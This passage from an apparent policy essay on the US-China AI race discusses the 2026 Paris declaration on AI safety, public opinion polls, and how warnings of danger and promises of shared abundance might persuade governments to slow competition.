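The Paris Call, issued on 9 November, is closer to Drexler's language. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) says its signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all" and describes it as an unprecedented driver of progress. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States and China did not. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety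 group, said the call was too weak.

Direct talks between the United States and China would matter more. Earlier in 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks about AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

### Whom to tell, and what to tell them

The precedents suggest that small groups of experts with access to leaders in both countries would work better than a public campaign. Evangelista found that outsiders had trouble reaching Soviet leaders, but that the leaders could change policy quickly once persuaded. China may be similar. In the United States, advocates would also have to persuade Congress, the armed forces and AI companies, and keep their support when the president changes.

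Voters seem willing to let leaders ease the race somewhat. In April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. International rules have less support in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, but that Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

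Warnings of danger have a better record than promises of abundance. They moved opinion in the GovAI experiment, and Guterres cites danger as the reason for a framework. But warnings may not sway officials who dread losing the race, because they may accept a serious risk of disaster. Abundance could then supply a second argument, that a country that holds back still gets nearly everything it wants. That argument should be paired with an offer of a specific share, with some of it handed over early, because rivals spend more competing for a large prize when they haven't agreed how to divide it. The argument would also be more convincing if Chinese and American experts wrote it together.

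The clearest sign that the idea of abundance had eased the race would be a government that was ahead giving up part of its lead and citing the growth it stood to lose. Weaker signs would be a joint draft that said how the gains would be divided and how each side would check the other, or military planners in both capitals testing a thousandfold expansion in their exercises and recommending restraint. Speeches about shared prosperity would not be enough, because a government seeking dominance could give them too. If forecasts of abundance are cited mainly in requests for larger military AI budgets, spreading them will have made the race worse.
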